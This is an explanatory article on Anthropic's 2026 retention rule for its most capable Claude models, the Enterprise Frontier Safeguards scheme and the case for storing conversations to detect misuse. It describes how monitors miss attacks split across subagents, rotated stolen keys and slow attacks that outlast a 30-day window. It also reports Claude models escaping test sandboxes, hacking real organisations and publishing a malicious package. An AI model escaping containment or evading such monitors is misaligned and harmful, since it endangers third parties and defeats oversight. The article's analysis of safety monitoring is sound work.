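# Anthropic's August 2026 plan to let business customers hold their own retained data

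## What did Reuters report in August 2026, and what came of it?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that sells access to its Claude models. Businesses use the models to write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. On 20 August 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to change a rule it had introduced ten weeks earlier. Under that rule, businesses could use its most capable models only if their exchanges with those models were stored for 30 days. The 30-day requirement would remain, but customers could keep the stored material in cloud accounts that they rent and control.

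The Reuters report, by Deborah Sophia, was a few bullet points long and relied on one unnamed source. The source said Anthropic expected to release a new safety system later that year, had been working on the changes for months, and was coordinating with over 100 customers, including the business software company Salesforce. Sophia credited Bloomberg News with publishing the story first, earlier the same day.

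Bloomberg also cited an unnamed source. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* relayed Bloomberg's account that Anthropic had spent those months working with customers in highly regulated industries. Anthropic did not immediately answer PYMNTS's request for comment. Bloomberg's source also said that Anthropic had started on the new system before customers began to criticise the June rule, according to Techzine's *Anthropic lets companies store AI data in their own cloud*. The Reuters story does not include this claim. If it is right, the change was less of a retreat than it looked. But the claim makes the company look good, and the source's connection to the company is not public. Bloomberg and Reuters may also have spoken to the same person, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations.

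Two named Anthropic employees soon supported the reports in posts on X. Sholto Douglas, a member of the company's technical staff, wrote the same Thursday that Anthropic had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the data in infrastructure the customer owns and monitors it through "automated systems we provide to you". The Stack, in *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*, quoted the post and wrote that Douglas "appeared to confirm" the reports, since Anthropic had still made no official announcement. Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding tool Claude Code, added that the system would arrive in the autumn. it-daily's *Anthropic Allows Enterprise Customers Own Storage of AI Data* (2026) treated Cherny's post as confirmation, but noted that nobody yet knew how Anthropic would run its monitoring inside a customer's environment.

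### What happens to a request

Many businesses use Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A law firm's software might send a contract with an instruction to list the risky clauses. The contract and instruction are the prompt, and the list Claude returns is the output, or response. The firm can send its requests directly to Anthropic or through a cloud company that offers Claude, as Amazon does on Bedrock, Microsoft on Foundry and Google on Google Cloud.

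Who holds the retained data depends on which service the customer uses. Anthropic explains in *API and data retention*, a reference page for developers, that it handles the data itself when requests come through its own API. On Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the data stays in the cloud provider's environment. So even under the June rule, Anthropic never stored some customers' conversations. The cloud provider stored them instead, but not in storage that the customer controlled.

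Data retention means keeping prompts and outputs after the model has responded, and under zero data retention (ZDR) the AI company does not store them. Anthropic makes exceptions where it must comply with the law or combat misuse. It also keeps the results from its classifiers, which are automated models that score text for signs of harm, so a request's score may remain after its text is gone. Anthropic now calls its original arrangement Legacy ZDR to distinguish it from the version that came out of the August plan. Legacy ZDR screens each request separately, so it can miss an attack spread over many requests that look harmless individually.

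Encryption scrambles stored data so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. With a customer-managed encryption key, the customer controls that key and can cut off access. An AI company could store encrypted files that it can't open, and a customer could keep files in its own storage while letting someone else's software read them. The statement "customers keep the data on their own cloud" therefore specifies where the data is, but not who or what can read it.

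The models in question come in pairs. Each Fable model shares one underlying model with the Mythos model of the same number but has additional safeguards, particularly around cyberattacks and biology, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Fable is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic calls both Mythos-class models. It also uses the formal label Covered Model for any Claude model it considers capable enough to need 30-day retention by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 9 June 2026, the 5.1 pair from 31 August, and the 5.2 pair from 9 November. Older and less capable Claude models stayed under each customer's existing terms.

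### From June to December

- 9 June 2026: Anthropic's retention rule takes effect with the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The new requirement falls on organisations that had ZDR, since others already had their data retained.
- 19 August: OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, previews Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting misuse across requests while keeping ZDR, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).
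- 20 August: Bloomberg and then Reuters report Anthropic's plan, and Douglas posts about it on X.
- Late August: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the system in an interview with the broadcaster CNBC and mentions Salesforce's customer data, as PYMNTS noted in *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.
- 1 September: Anthropic announces the system under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on the day it unveils Fable 5.1.
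- 23 to 25 November: the press reports that EFS is open to customers as a public beta, a release for general trial before the finished product.
- Early December: EFS stands beside the older arrangements in Anthropic's documentation, and 30-day retention remains the default for every Covered Model.

The exact date in November is slightly uncertain. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. A day later, Kovacs (2026) described the product as entering public beta in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Pogorelec (2026) gave the fullest account on 25 November in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, including the platforms where customers could use the product.

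According to Anthropic, by early December a business with sensitive data could choose from three special arrangements on the Claude API. Legacy ZDR excludes Covered Models unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. HIPAA readiness is a set of protections for American health records that does not require immediate deletion. EFS, the newest, lets eligible organisations use Covered Models while Anthropic itself stores none of their prompts or outputs. A company that has Legacy ZDR and does nothing further gets an error message when it sends a request to Fable 5. It can instead switch on ordinary 30-day retention for a single workspace, a separate compartment of its account, and leave the rest of its work under the old terms.

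### The reported claims against events

Most of what the source told Reuters held up. The claim about the 30 days is the awkward one.

| Claim in the Reuters report | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will still require 30 days of retention | It remains the default for Covered Models; the EFS announcement gave no number of days for customer-held data | Confirmed as the default; not addressed for EFS |
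| Customers may keep the data on their own cloud | EFS offers this as an opt-in | Confirmed |
| Business customers will get this option | EFS is open to "eligible" organisations | Changed: narrower |
| A new safety system will come later in the year | Announcement on 1 September, public beta in late November | Confirmed, as a beta |
| The changes had been in the works for months | Anthropic gave no starting date | Not addressed |
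| Over 100 customers, including Salesforce, took part | Anthropic gave the same figure and named Salesforce | Confirmed by Anthropic |

Anthropic's 1 September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, said that automated systems would analyse "a rolling window of traffic" but did not give the window's length. Press accounts differed on the retention period. The Stack, in *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data retention policy*, wrote that customers would store the data "under their own retention policies", which suggests that each customer sets the period. DeepLearning.AI, in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, wrote that the 30-day requirement would stay and only the location would change, as Reuters had reported. The announcement is compatible with either reading, so it does not prove that the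 leaked 30-day figure carried over to EFS, though 30 days remained the rule for everyone else.

The figure of 100 customers has better support, though nearly all of it probably comes from a single count by the company. Reuters had the figure from a source, Douglas repeated it on X, and Anthropic put it in the announcement. The announcement also gives names that outsiders can check. Besides Salesforce, it lists Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard and Visa, and an association whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. It includes customer endorsements too. The one about the payments company Stripe describes keeping conversation logs in Stripe's own Amazon account, and the one from the data company Snowflake describes a partnership to design the system. These endorsements are decent evidence that large companies had seen the design and that customer-held storage was central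 to it, but poor evidence of how customers in general felt, because Anthropic chose which ones to print.

Anthropic's announcement is slightly at odds with the account of Bloomberg's source, who said the months of work began before the criticism. According to Anthropic, the company introduced 30-day retention, many enterprises found it difficult to use models on those terms, and "we therefore sat down with customers" to design something better. Only a start date for the work would settle the question, but the two accounts can both be true if Anthropic began building early and consulted customers later, or if customers raised difficulties in private before anyone complained in public.

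The beta also fell somewhat short of what Anthropic had promised in September. Anthropic had listed Microsoft Foundry as a supported platform and Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage as a place where customers could keep their data. When the beta opened, Pogorelec found EFS available on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's and Google's, with storage on Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. Foundry support was still to come, so a bank that had built its systems on Microsoft's cloud was still waiting in late November. This doesn't contradict the Reuters report, whose source had spoken only of a system "later this year". But Anthropic met its stated goal of broad availability in the autumn only if a beta for eligible customers counts as broad.

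The Reuters item also needs a correction where Sophia wrote that OpenAI's rival system "avoids retaining customer data". Axios had reported the day before that the data could stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or that OpenAI could store it encrypted with keys the customer controls. The data is stored in either case, so the two companies' plans were closer than the Reuters item suggested. Douglas remarked on X that the companies had reached "the same solution".

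### What the report left out

Reuters described where the data would go and had nothing on who would act when the monitoring found something. That turned out to be among the larger changes. Under the June rule, a small set of reviewers approved by Anthropic could read a conversation if an automated system flagged it. With EFS the alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and Anthropic requires no review by its employees. Anthropic's name for such an alert is a Safety Case, and it contains no prompts or responses. (Elsewhere in AI safety the phrase usually means a structured argument that a system is safe to use.)

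Reuters also didn't mention encryption keys. Anthropic had announced that customers could protect the stored data with their own keys, as a separate opt-in from storage, and control access policies and audit logs. By the time of the beta, as Pogorelec described it, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's could review the conversations, but the provider's automated monitoring systems still could. A reader of the August report could easily have taken "greater control over their data" to mean that the AI company would no longer look at it in any form.

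The report also did not indicate what would happen between the announcement and the launch. Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready, and later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. Anthropic limits it to a customer's own internal business applications and may withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Companies that received it were temporarily exempt from the 30-day requirement, though the source had told Reuters that the requirement would stay.

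## What did the June 2026 retention rule require?

Anthropic announced the requirement, which these companies temporarily avoided, on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the launch post, it wrote that it would require "30-day retention for all traffic on Mythos-class models", on its own services and on those of the cloud companies. It explained that some attacks show up only across many requests. It promised not to use the stored material to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety.

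The rule changed nothing for most Claude users. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the help page that set out the rule in June, exempted people on consumer plans and companies whose staff used the Claude chat app through an Enterprise subscription, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule applied to organisations with ZDR, whether they had it in workspaces on Anthropic's own platform, in Claude Code, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

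The research firm Forrester wrote in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that using a Mythos-class model voids a zero-retention agreement "for that traffic" and that there was no opt-out. The first point is right, since older models stayed under their existing terms, but the second may be slightly too strong. In June, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, told customers who needed zero data retention for compliance that they could ask their account manager, and that AWS would decide case by case with the model's developer. That passage, in AWS's *Data retention*, covers models in general and does not show that anyone obtained an exception for Fable 5 that month.

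The rule had been in effect for three days when Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers on 12 June to comply with a US government export control directive. Access returned on 1 July with the retention requirement unchanged, according to attorney Richard Lutkus's *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (2026).

### How a model comes under the rule

Anthropic defines a Covered Model as one that is a substantial step up from earlier generations in areas such as software engineering, scientific reasoning or cybersecurity, and that creates elevated risk if someone misuses it. Anthropic refers to "capability thresholds" but gives no benchmark or score for them, so customers can't tell from the definition whether the next model will qualify. Once Anthropic adds a model to the list, the rule applies to it on every platform that offers it.

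In practice the designations have been easy to predict. Anthropic's first published list held only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company has added each later pair. The original two are still listed, so customers cannot avoid the requirement by moving back to an older Fable model.

### Who holds the data on each platform

The same rule applies everywhere, but which company holds the data varies. That depends largely on which company is the data processor, the legal term for a business that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. The table shows the arrangements in early December for customers on the default terms.

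| Platform | Where the customer turns retention on | Who holds the retained data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | One workspace at a time | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | One workspace at a time | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | An account in one region, or a single project | AWS |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed version | A project | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | An Azure subscription | Anthropic, as data processor |

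Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's own service, accessed through Amazon, and follows Anthropic's retention policy, whereas Bedrock is Amazon's service. Google Cloud has two versions of Claude. Anthropic manages one of them, where it is the data processor and applies the same retention policy as on its own API.

The June documents conflict on whether data retained from Amazon Bedrock stayed inside AWS. Anthropic said on its help page that retained data "stays in your AWS environment". In its launch post for Fable 5, AWS warned customers that once they opted in, their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Bedrock customers choose a retention mode, and each model works only with certain modes. In June, Fable 5 worked with just one, provider_data_share, under which AWS shared prompts and outputs with Anthropic for up to 30 days. For every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had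 stayed inside AWS and the model's developer never saw it, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

AWS's account is more credible than Anthropic's on this point, because AWS ran the service and its customers had to turn on the sharing themselves. Anthropic's page still stated that "onboarding details will be shared" when the models became available, which suggests that it was written before the arrangements were final. Anthropic may well have held some Bedrock data in June, so its current documentation, which states that this data stays with Amazon, is not a reliable guide to that month.

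AWS later stopped sharing the data with Anthropic. *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) records that a developer at the Japanese firm Classmethod still had to set provider_data_share on 5 July. By the time Fable 5.1 came out, AWS asked for a different mode, aws_review, and said that the model did not require sharing data with Anthropic. (HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS* is a copy of the launch post.) Under aws_review, AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days and its own staff do any human review. The current version of AWS's *Data retention* calls the old mode "legacy" and states that Bedrock does not share content with model developers today. Bedrock customers got much of what they wanted without joining EFS, though Amazon's employees can still read some of their conversations.

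It is less clear how much they can read. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says human review is possible for traffic that a classifier has flagged, but AWS's page on retention modes allows review "on any request" to a model such as Fable 5.

**Google Cloud.** Before a project can use Fable or Mythos, someone with authority to bind the customer must accept an addendum on advanced AI safety. Google then keeps logs of every prompt and response for up to 30 days, in the region the customer has chosen for the project. It does not encrypt these logs with customer-managed keys. Both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on the logs, and authorised Google employees may look at flagged prompts. These terms come from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, which also covers Claude despite its title. Google adds that customers must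 enable sharing of this data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That sentence doesn't mention the later models, so it may be left over from the summer. Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the logs where they are, but neither company says whether they do.

Microsoft Foundry customers got less separation from Anthropic because, according to Microsoft, Anthropic operates the models there and is the data processor. Microsoft also sells a version hosted on its Azure cloud, but Anthropic remains the processor for that version too, and content flagged for Anthropic's reviewers can leave Azure (InfoQ, 2026). A company with zero data retention (ZDR) on Foundry must create a separate Azure subscription before it can use a Covered Model.

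The customer controlled none of this storage. The phrase "your AWS environment" meant Amazon's systems, though it could easily suggest storage under the customer's control. Anthropic later shortened it to "stays in AWS".

### Who can read the data, and when Anthropic deletes it

Anthropic has rewritten the help page since June, and the privacy passage changed the most. The table compares the June version with the current one, whose title now refers to Covered Models.

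| | June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a conversation | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Only through "a controlled access path", for example after an automated flag for "potential harm" |
| Limits on reviewers | A small approved group, with tools that prevent copying, export and download | A small approved group; no mention of the tools |
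| Record of access | A tamper-proof log of every access | The same |
| What Anthropic may keep after 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or that the law requires it to keep | Data that automated systems have flagged, or that the law requires it to keep |
| White paper on the design | Linked | No link |

The new text opens with a firmer promise that by default no Anthropic personnel can read retained conversations, but its exceptions are looser. The June page presented two grounds for access as the only ones. The new text gives a flag as an example of a ground, which leaves room for others, and no longer requires the harm to be serious.

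The change to deletion probably matters more. A safety investigation implies that a person has decided to look into a conversation, whereas a classifier can flag one by itself, and classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned Fable 5's blocking classifiers cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests. Those classifiers are not necessarily the ones that decide what Anthropic keeps, but the same kind of error would now be enough to keep a harmless conversation past the 30 days. Anthropic may only have meant to describe its existing practice more accurately. Its separate page on Covered Models still has the older wording about a safety investigation, so the two current pages do not quite agree.

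Anthropic made these edits before EFS existed. Between the other two versions of the page, it published one that already has the new wording on access and deletion but still links to the white paper. That version names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it very likely predates the 5.1 models.

Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, a limit given in its developer documentation but in neither version of the help page. This was already the limit in June, when PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relayed a report that it applied to content flagged for violating Anthropic's usage policy. The exception for flagged material also covers customers with Legacy ZDR, so Anthropic can keep a flagged conversation that long whether or not the customer has accepted 30-day retention. The June rule added the storage of all unflagged material.

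The pages also word the 30-day period differently. The help page says that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days, the Covered Models page says "at least 30 days", and AWS and Google say "up to 30 days". These probably describe the same deletion schedule for ordinary traffic, but "at least 30 days" doesn't give a lawyer a maximum to write into a contract.

The access log was one of the "new privacy protections" in the launch post, and reviewers cannot suppress or alter its entries. Lutkus noted that Anthropic said it had "instituted" this logging, and asked whether anyone had tracked such access before. The log is also of limited use to customers who can't see it, and Anthropic offers access transparency logs, along with customer-managed encryption keys, only to eligible organisations.

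The white paper, which Lutkus identifies as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*, was the fullest public account of these controls. Anthropic said it covered the privacy controls and the threat model for the retained data, which describes who might try to get at the data and how. According to Forrester, it also explained when Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days. The current help page doesn't link to the paper and mentions only a "documented information security program", which gives security teams much less detail.

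### A worked example

Suppose a bank has Legacy ZDR across its whole organisation on the Claude API. It has one workspace for loan documents and another for customer letters, and it now wants Fable 5 to help its programmers.

An administrator creates a new workspace for the programmers, because the bank's Default Workspace always follows the organisation's setting. On the data retention page of Anthropic's console, the administrator selects the new workspace, chooses "Standard data retention (30-day retention)" and saves. A dialog box then shows the terms for that workspace, and retention starts only when the administrator accepts them. The programmers' workspace can then use Fable 5, and Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs. The loan and letter workspaces still have ZDR.

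If an employee now tries Fable 5 from the loan workspace, the API rejects the request with error code 400 and the message "your organization or workspace must have data retention enabled". The attempt doesn't change the bank's terms, so the bank can't switch to retention by accident. Lutkus adds that in tools with a model menu, Fable 5 is missing or greyed out for organisations with ZDR, and a shortcut that normally selects the best model selects Opus instead.

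Anthropic says that ZDR is not available in any workspace where Covered Models can be accessed, so the bank should assume that Anthropic also keeps requests to older models sent from the programmers' workspace. If the programmers want to run customer records through Opus 4.8 under ZDR, they need to use another workspace. On Bedrock, the customer's setting only permits retention, and each model's own requirement determines whether it happens. A single project can therefore use both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with AWS storing only the Fable 5 traffic.

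## Why would misuse detection need stored conversations?

Anthropic wants this text stored because some misuse does not show in any single request. Under Legacy ZDR, a classifier checks each request as it arrives, and the text is not kept afterwards. Anthropic has to keep something from each request so that software can compare requests from different days, sessions and accounts. OpenAI agrees that a monitor needs context over time, but it designed its own way of keeping that context.

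A classifier that screens one request at a time can usually still read the earlier messages in that conversation. Claude's API does not normally remember a conversation, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation again with each new message. (Anthropic tells ZDR customers to do this when they get an error from a newer feature that holds the conversation in memory.) But the classifier can't read other conversations, even one that the same person started a minute earlier, so the argument for storage is strongest for harms that spread across conversations.

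### Harms that spread across conversations

One of Anthropic's examples is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. The classifier may stop nearly all of them and still miss one, but hundreds of near-copies from the same account are much easier to notice than a single request. This example is a weak argument for 30 days of storage, though, because a script can send hundreds of requests in minutes, and a system that kept an hour of traffic would catch it.

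An attacker can also divide the work so that each piece looks innocent. The attacker might ask how a company's login system works in one conversation, request a script that copies a database in another, and request a summary of customer records in a third. System administrators ask for all of these things every day. AI agents make the division easier, because a lead agent can give each piece to a subagent that has its own conversation and sees only that piece. Using several accounts hides the plan further.

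Stolen credentials are a different problem. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's software, and anyone who copies it can send requests in that customer's name. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. They look odd only when compared with the customer's usual activity, so the monitor needs a record of past use. That record doesn't need to include the text of the conversations. If a payroll company's key suddenly starts sending many requests from a new country at three in the morning, the times and network addresses are enough to raise suspicion.

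Sometimes an agent exceeds its instructions even though nobody intends any harm. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database. If this happens within one conversation, a classifier can check the whole conversation as it happens. Stored conversations help when the work runs across several sessions or subagents, or when the classifier missed the problem and someone has to review what happened.

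### A worked calculation

Some invented numbers show how weak evidence adds up. Suppose that 1 account in 100,000 is malicious, and that a malicious account is three times as likely as an innocent one to send a given suspicious request. The three is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio for each new piece of independent evidence. After n suspicious requests:

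odds that the account is malicious = (1 ÷ 99,999) × 3ⁿ

| Suspicious requests | Odds, malicious to innocent | Probability that the account is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 4 | 81 to 100,000 | 0.08% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 100,000 | 6% |
| 12 | 531,441 to 100,000, or about 5 to 1 | 84% |

Among accounts that have made one suspicious request, about 33,000 are innocent for every malicious one. No company could ban them all or read all their conversations. Among accounts that have made twelve suspicious requests, about five in six are malicious, so it makes sense for someone to investigate.

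This result holds only if, once we know whether an account is malicious, one suspicious request doesn't change the chance of another. Real requests are often linked. A firm that tests its clients' security will send twelve suspicious requests for the same innocent reason. If the later requests add no evidence to the first, the odds that the account is malicious stay at 3 to 100,000 however many arrive. If the twelve provide as much evidence as four independent requests, the odds are 81 to 100,000, and an investigator who judged the account malicious would still be wrong more than 99 times out of 100.

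The calculation also leaves out the account's ordinary requests, which are evidence of innocence. Suppose 3% of a malicious account's requests are suspicious, against 1% of an innocent account's. Twelve suspicious requests among 400 then give odds of only about 1 to 500 that the account is malicious. A large company can send far more than 400 requests in a day, so a monitor has to work out which requests belong to the same user or task to keep innocent traffic from hiding the evidence of misuse.

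Links between requests can also strengthen the evidence. Each of the three conversations about the login system, the database and the customer records might have a likelihood ratio close to one. But if they all concern the same company, and the person asking doesn't work there, together they are much more incriminating than their separate scores would indicate. The monitor can detect this only if it has a record of what the requests were about.

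### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic has published many accounts of real misuse, but they are more detailed about what the attackers did than about how Anthropic found them.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* attributed the discovery of this and the other cases to internal monitoring systems. "Internal monitoring" could mean a classifier reacting to one request or a search through months of logs. Stored conversations probably helped Anthropic reconstruct the campaign, but this doesn't show they were needed to detect it.

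The espionage campaign of the same year fits the argument better. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. It presented pieces of the attack to Claude as routine technical tasks, without the wider context, which is how an attacker would try to get past screening that checks one request at a time. Anthropic then spent about ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. That mapping would be hard without stored records, though it is less clear what first alerted the company.

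A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic described successful intrusions or data theft at three of them. The operators used lead agents that divided the work among many subagents, and they saved target lists and stolen passwords so that each session could continue from the last. Pogorelec used this case to explain why EFS looks across requests. The case illustrates the point well, but Anthropic didn't state how it discovered the group. The account includes a month's tally of more than a dozen possible new software flaws, so investigators very likely had weeks of activity to read. Stored data therefore seems to have helped Anthropic understand the operation, but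 it is unclear whether it helped detect it.

The same publication describes two cases of stolen keys that are more directly relevant to business customers. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political groups and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist rotated among the keys so that the traffic would blend in with that of their real owners, which can defeat a monitor that looks only at volume. These cases show that the threat is real, but not that storing conversations stops it quickly, since the keys kept working for weeks. Anthropic didn't disclose whether the owners had ZDR. If they had ordinary retention, the misuse continued even though the conversations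 were stored.

Anthropic sometimes learns of misuse from outside the company. It found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and then examined the account. Stored conversations let investigators check such a tip even if every automated monitor missed the misuse.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out more by how they orchestrate their work than by technical skill, and orchestration is easier to see across many requests. But Anthropic didn't break the total down by detection method, so we can't tell how many of the 832 a classifier reading one request at a time would have missed.

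Anthropic used stored data to discover incidents involving its own models. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 stored runs of its own cybersecurity tests, and within a day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models reached the internet from tests that should have had no connection and broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

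The search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The total was still four afterwards, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic would probably never have learned of these incidents without stored transcripts, but the incidents are imperfect evidence for the rule on customers' data. The transcripts were Anthropic's own, so keeping them didn't reduce any customer's privacy. The models were running without the usual safeguards, which Anthropic believes would have blocked the behaviour. Nobody checked the logs at the time, and the company acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Each break-in took place within a single test run, so a monitor would not have needed to connect separate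 conversations to spot it.

A 30-day limit would also have been too short. The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July dated from April, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts on the schedule it applies to customers, at least the transcripts of those two incidents would have been gone.

### Why 30 days?

Anthropic has argued that it must store data "for a meaningful period of time" but, as Help Net Security noted, it has not argued for 30 days in particular. The cases don't support a single period either. An hour would be enough to detect a burst of reworded prompts. Three weeks to a month would cover the stolen keys, the case that best fits the 30-day rule.

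A patient attacker can get around any fixed window. Suppose the attacker in the worked calculation sends one suspicious request a week. After twelve weeks the full record gives odds of about 5 to 1, but any 30-day window holds only four or five of the requests, and even five give odds of 243 to 100,000. Anthropic can keep flagged material for longer, but that helps only if something triggers a flag before the rest expires. Thirty days looks like a compromise between detection and privacy, and a reasonable one, but Anthropic's public explanation doesn't include a reason for choosing 30 days over 14 or 60.

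### Would risk scores be enough?

The worked calculation needs only one number from each request. A monitor could update an account's odds of misuse after each request, keep the running total and delete the text. It could keep that total for a year without exposing any contracts or medical records, so it would catch an attacker who works too slowly to be detected from 30 days of stored text. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers. In arguing that it can't analyse each request separately and "then instantaneously discard the data", Anthropic doesn't explain why it couldn't discard the text and keep the scores.

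Keeping only classifier scores would make some misuse harder to detect. Scores can't easily reveal an attack split into innocent-looking requests, because each request scores low and the evidence is in how they fit together. A score also reflects only what the classifier was looking for when the request came in. If Anthropic learns of a new kind of attack in October, it would need September's text to check whether the attack had already been used.

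The scores may also be missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons did not work on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with its models. An internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so anyone investigating afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts.

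A reviewer can't tell from a score whether an alarm was false. A security-testing firm and a criminal might have the same score, and the reviewer usually has to read what they wrote to tell them apart.

A company could compromise by keeping scores for everyone and storing text only after an account's total passed some threshold. This would avoid storing most customers' text and still give reviewers something to read when investigating a persistent attacker. It would lose the beginning of each campaign and miss attacks whose pieces never score highly. Anthropic could find out how large those losses would be by running both methods on the same past traffic and counting what each one caught, but its published case for the rule includes no such test. There is therefore a strong case for keeping something across requests, but the argument for keeping all the text, though plausible, is much less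 well supported.

### Are ZDR customers a likely source of attacks?

Anthropic individually approves the ZDR organisations that the June rule affected. An approved hospital or bank is unlikely to be a front for a hacking group. If nearly all attackers use ordinary accounts, whose conversations Anthropic could already keep, extending storage to approved customers adds a lot of sensitive data but helps catch few extra criminals. In the calculation, the starting odds for such a customer may be far lower than 1 to 100,000.

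The main reply is that keys can be stolen, and an attacker who has a bank's key doesn't need the bank's approval. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's September cases tricked an AI vendor's automated test system into handing over its keys, switched its attacks to those keys, and then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in about four days. Approved customers also have employees who may misuse their access, and some sell services to thousands of users whom Anthropic has never checked. Anthropic has not identified any of the stolen keys as belonging to a zero-data-retention customer, so its cases show that this route exists, but not that attackers often use it.

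### Would attackers switch models?

The rule covers only the most capable Claude models, and a careful attacker could use another model. In all the cyber operations Anthropic described in September, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The activist with the stolen keys had several AI models check the findings. An attacker with a ZDR customer's key can still send requests to Opus, and Anthropic will not store the text unless something flags it.

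The absence of cyber misuse on the newest models is hard to interpret. Their extra safeguards, the retention rule, or both may have kept attackers away. The models had also been on sale for only a short time, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

Still, the rule can be useful even if attackers avoid it. Anthropic introduced it because the new models can do more damage, and an attacker who settles for a weaker model is less dangerous. Some attackers do want the stronger models. The group that targeted AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The benefit lasts only while the unmonitored alternatives are clearly worse, so it will shrink as other developers' models catch up, while customers will continue to give up the same amount of privacy.

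## Why did customers object, and why did Anthropic change the rule?

Anthropic wrote that the businesses it consulted generally understood the security value of keeping data, but that many still found the models hard to use under the June rule, especially in regulated industries. These companies had already told their clients who would hold their data, and they worked under rules about who could read it.

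### Obstacles for regulated firms

A hypothetical software company sells a contract-review tool to 300 law firms and wants to run it on Fable 5. Its agreements list the outside companies that may store the firms' documents, and Anthropic isn't one of them. The company must therefore tell all 300 firms about the change and amend their agreements. If 20 firms refuse, it has to keep an older model running for them. Anthropic acknowledged this kind of work in its September announcement, and added that customers also have internal requirements for storing and auditing sensitive data.

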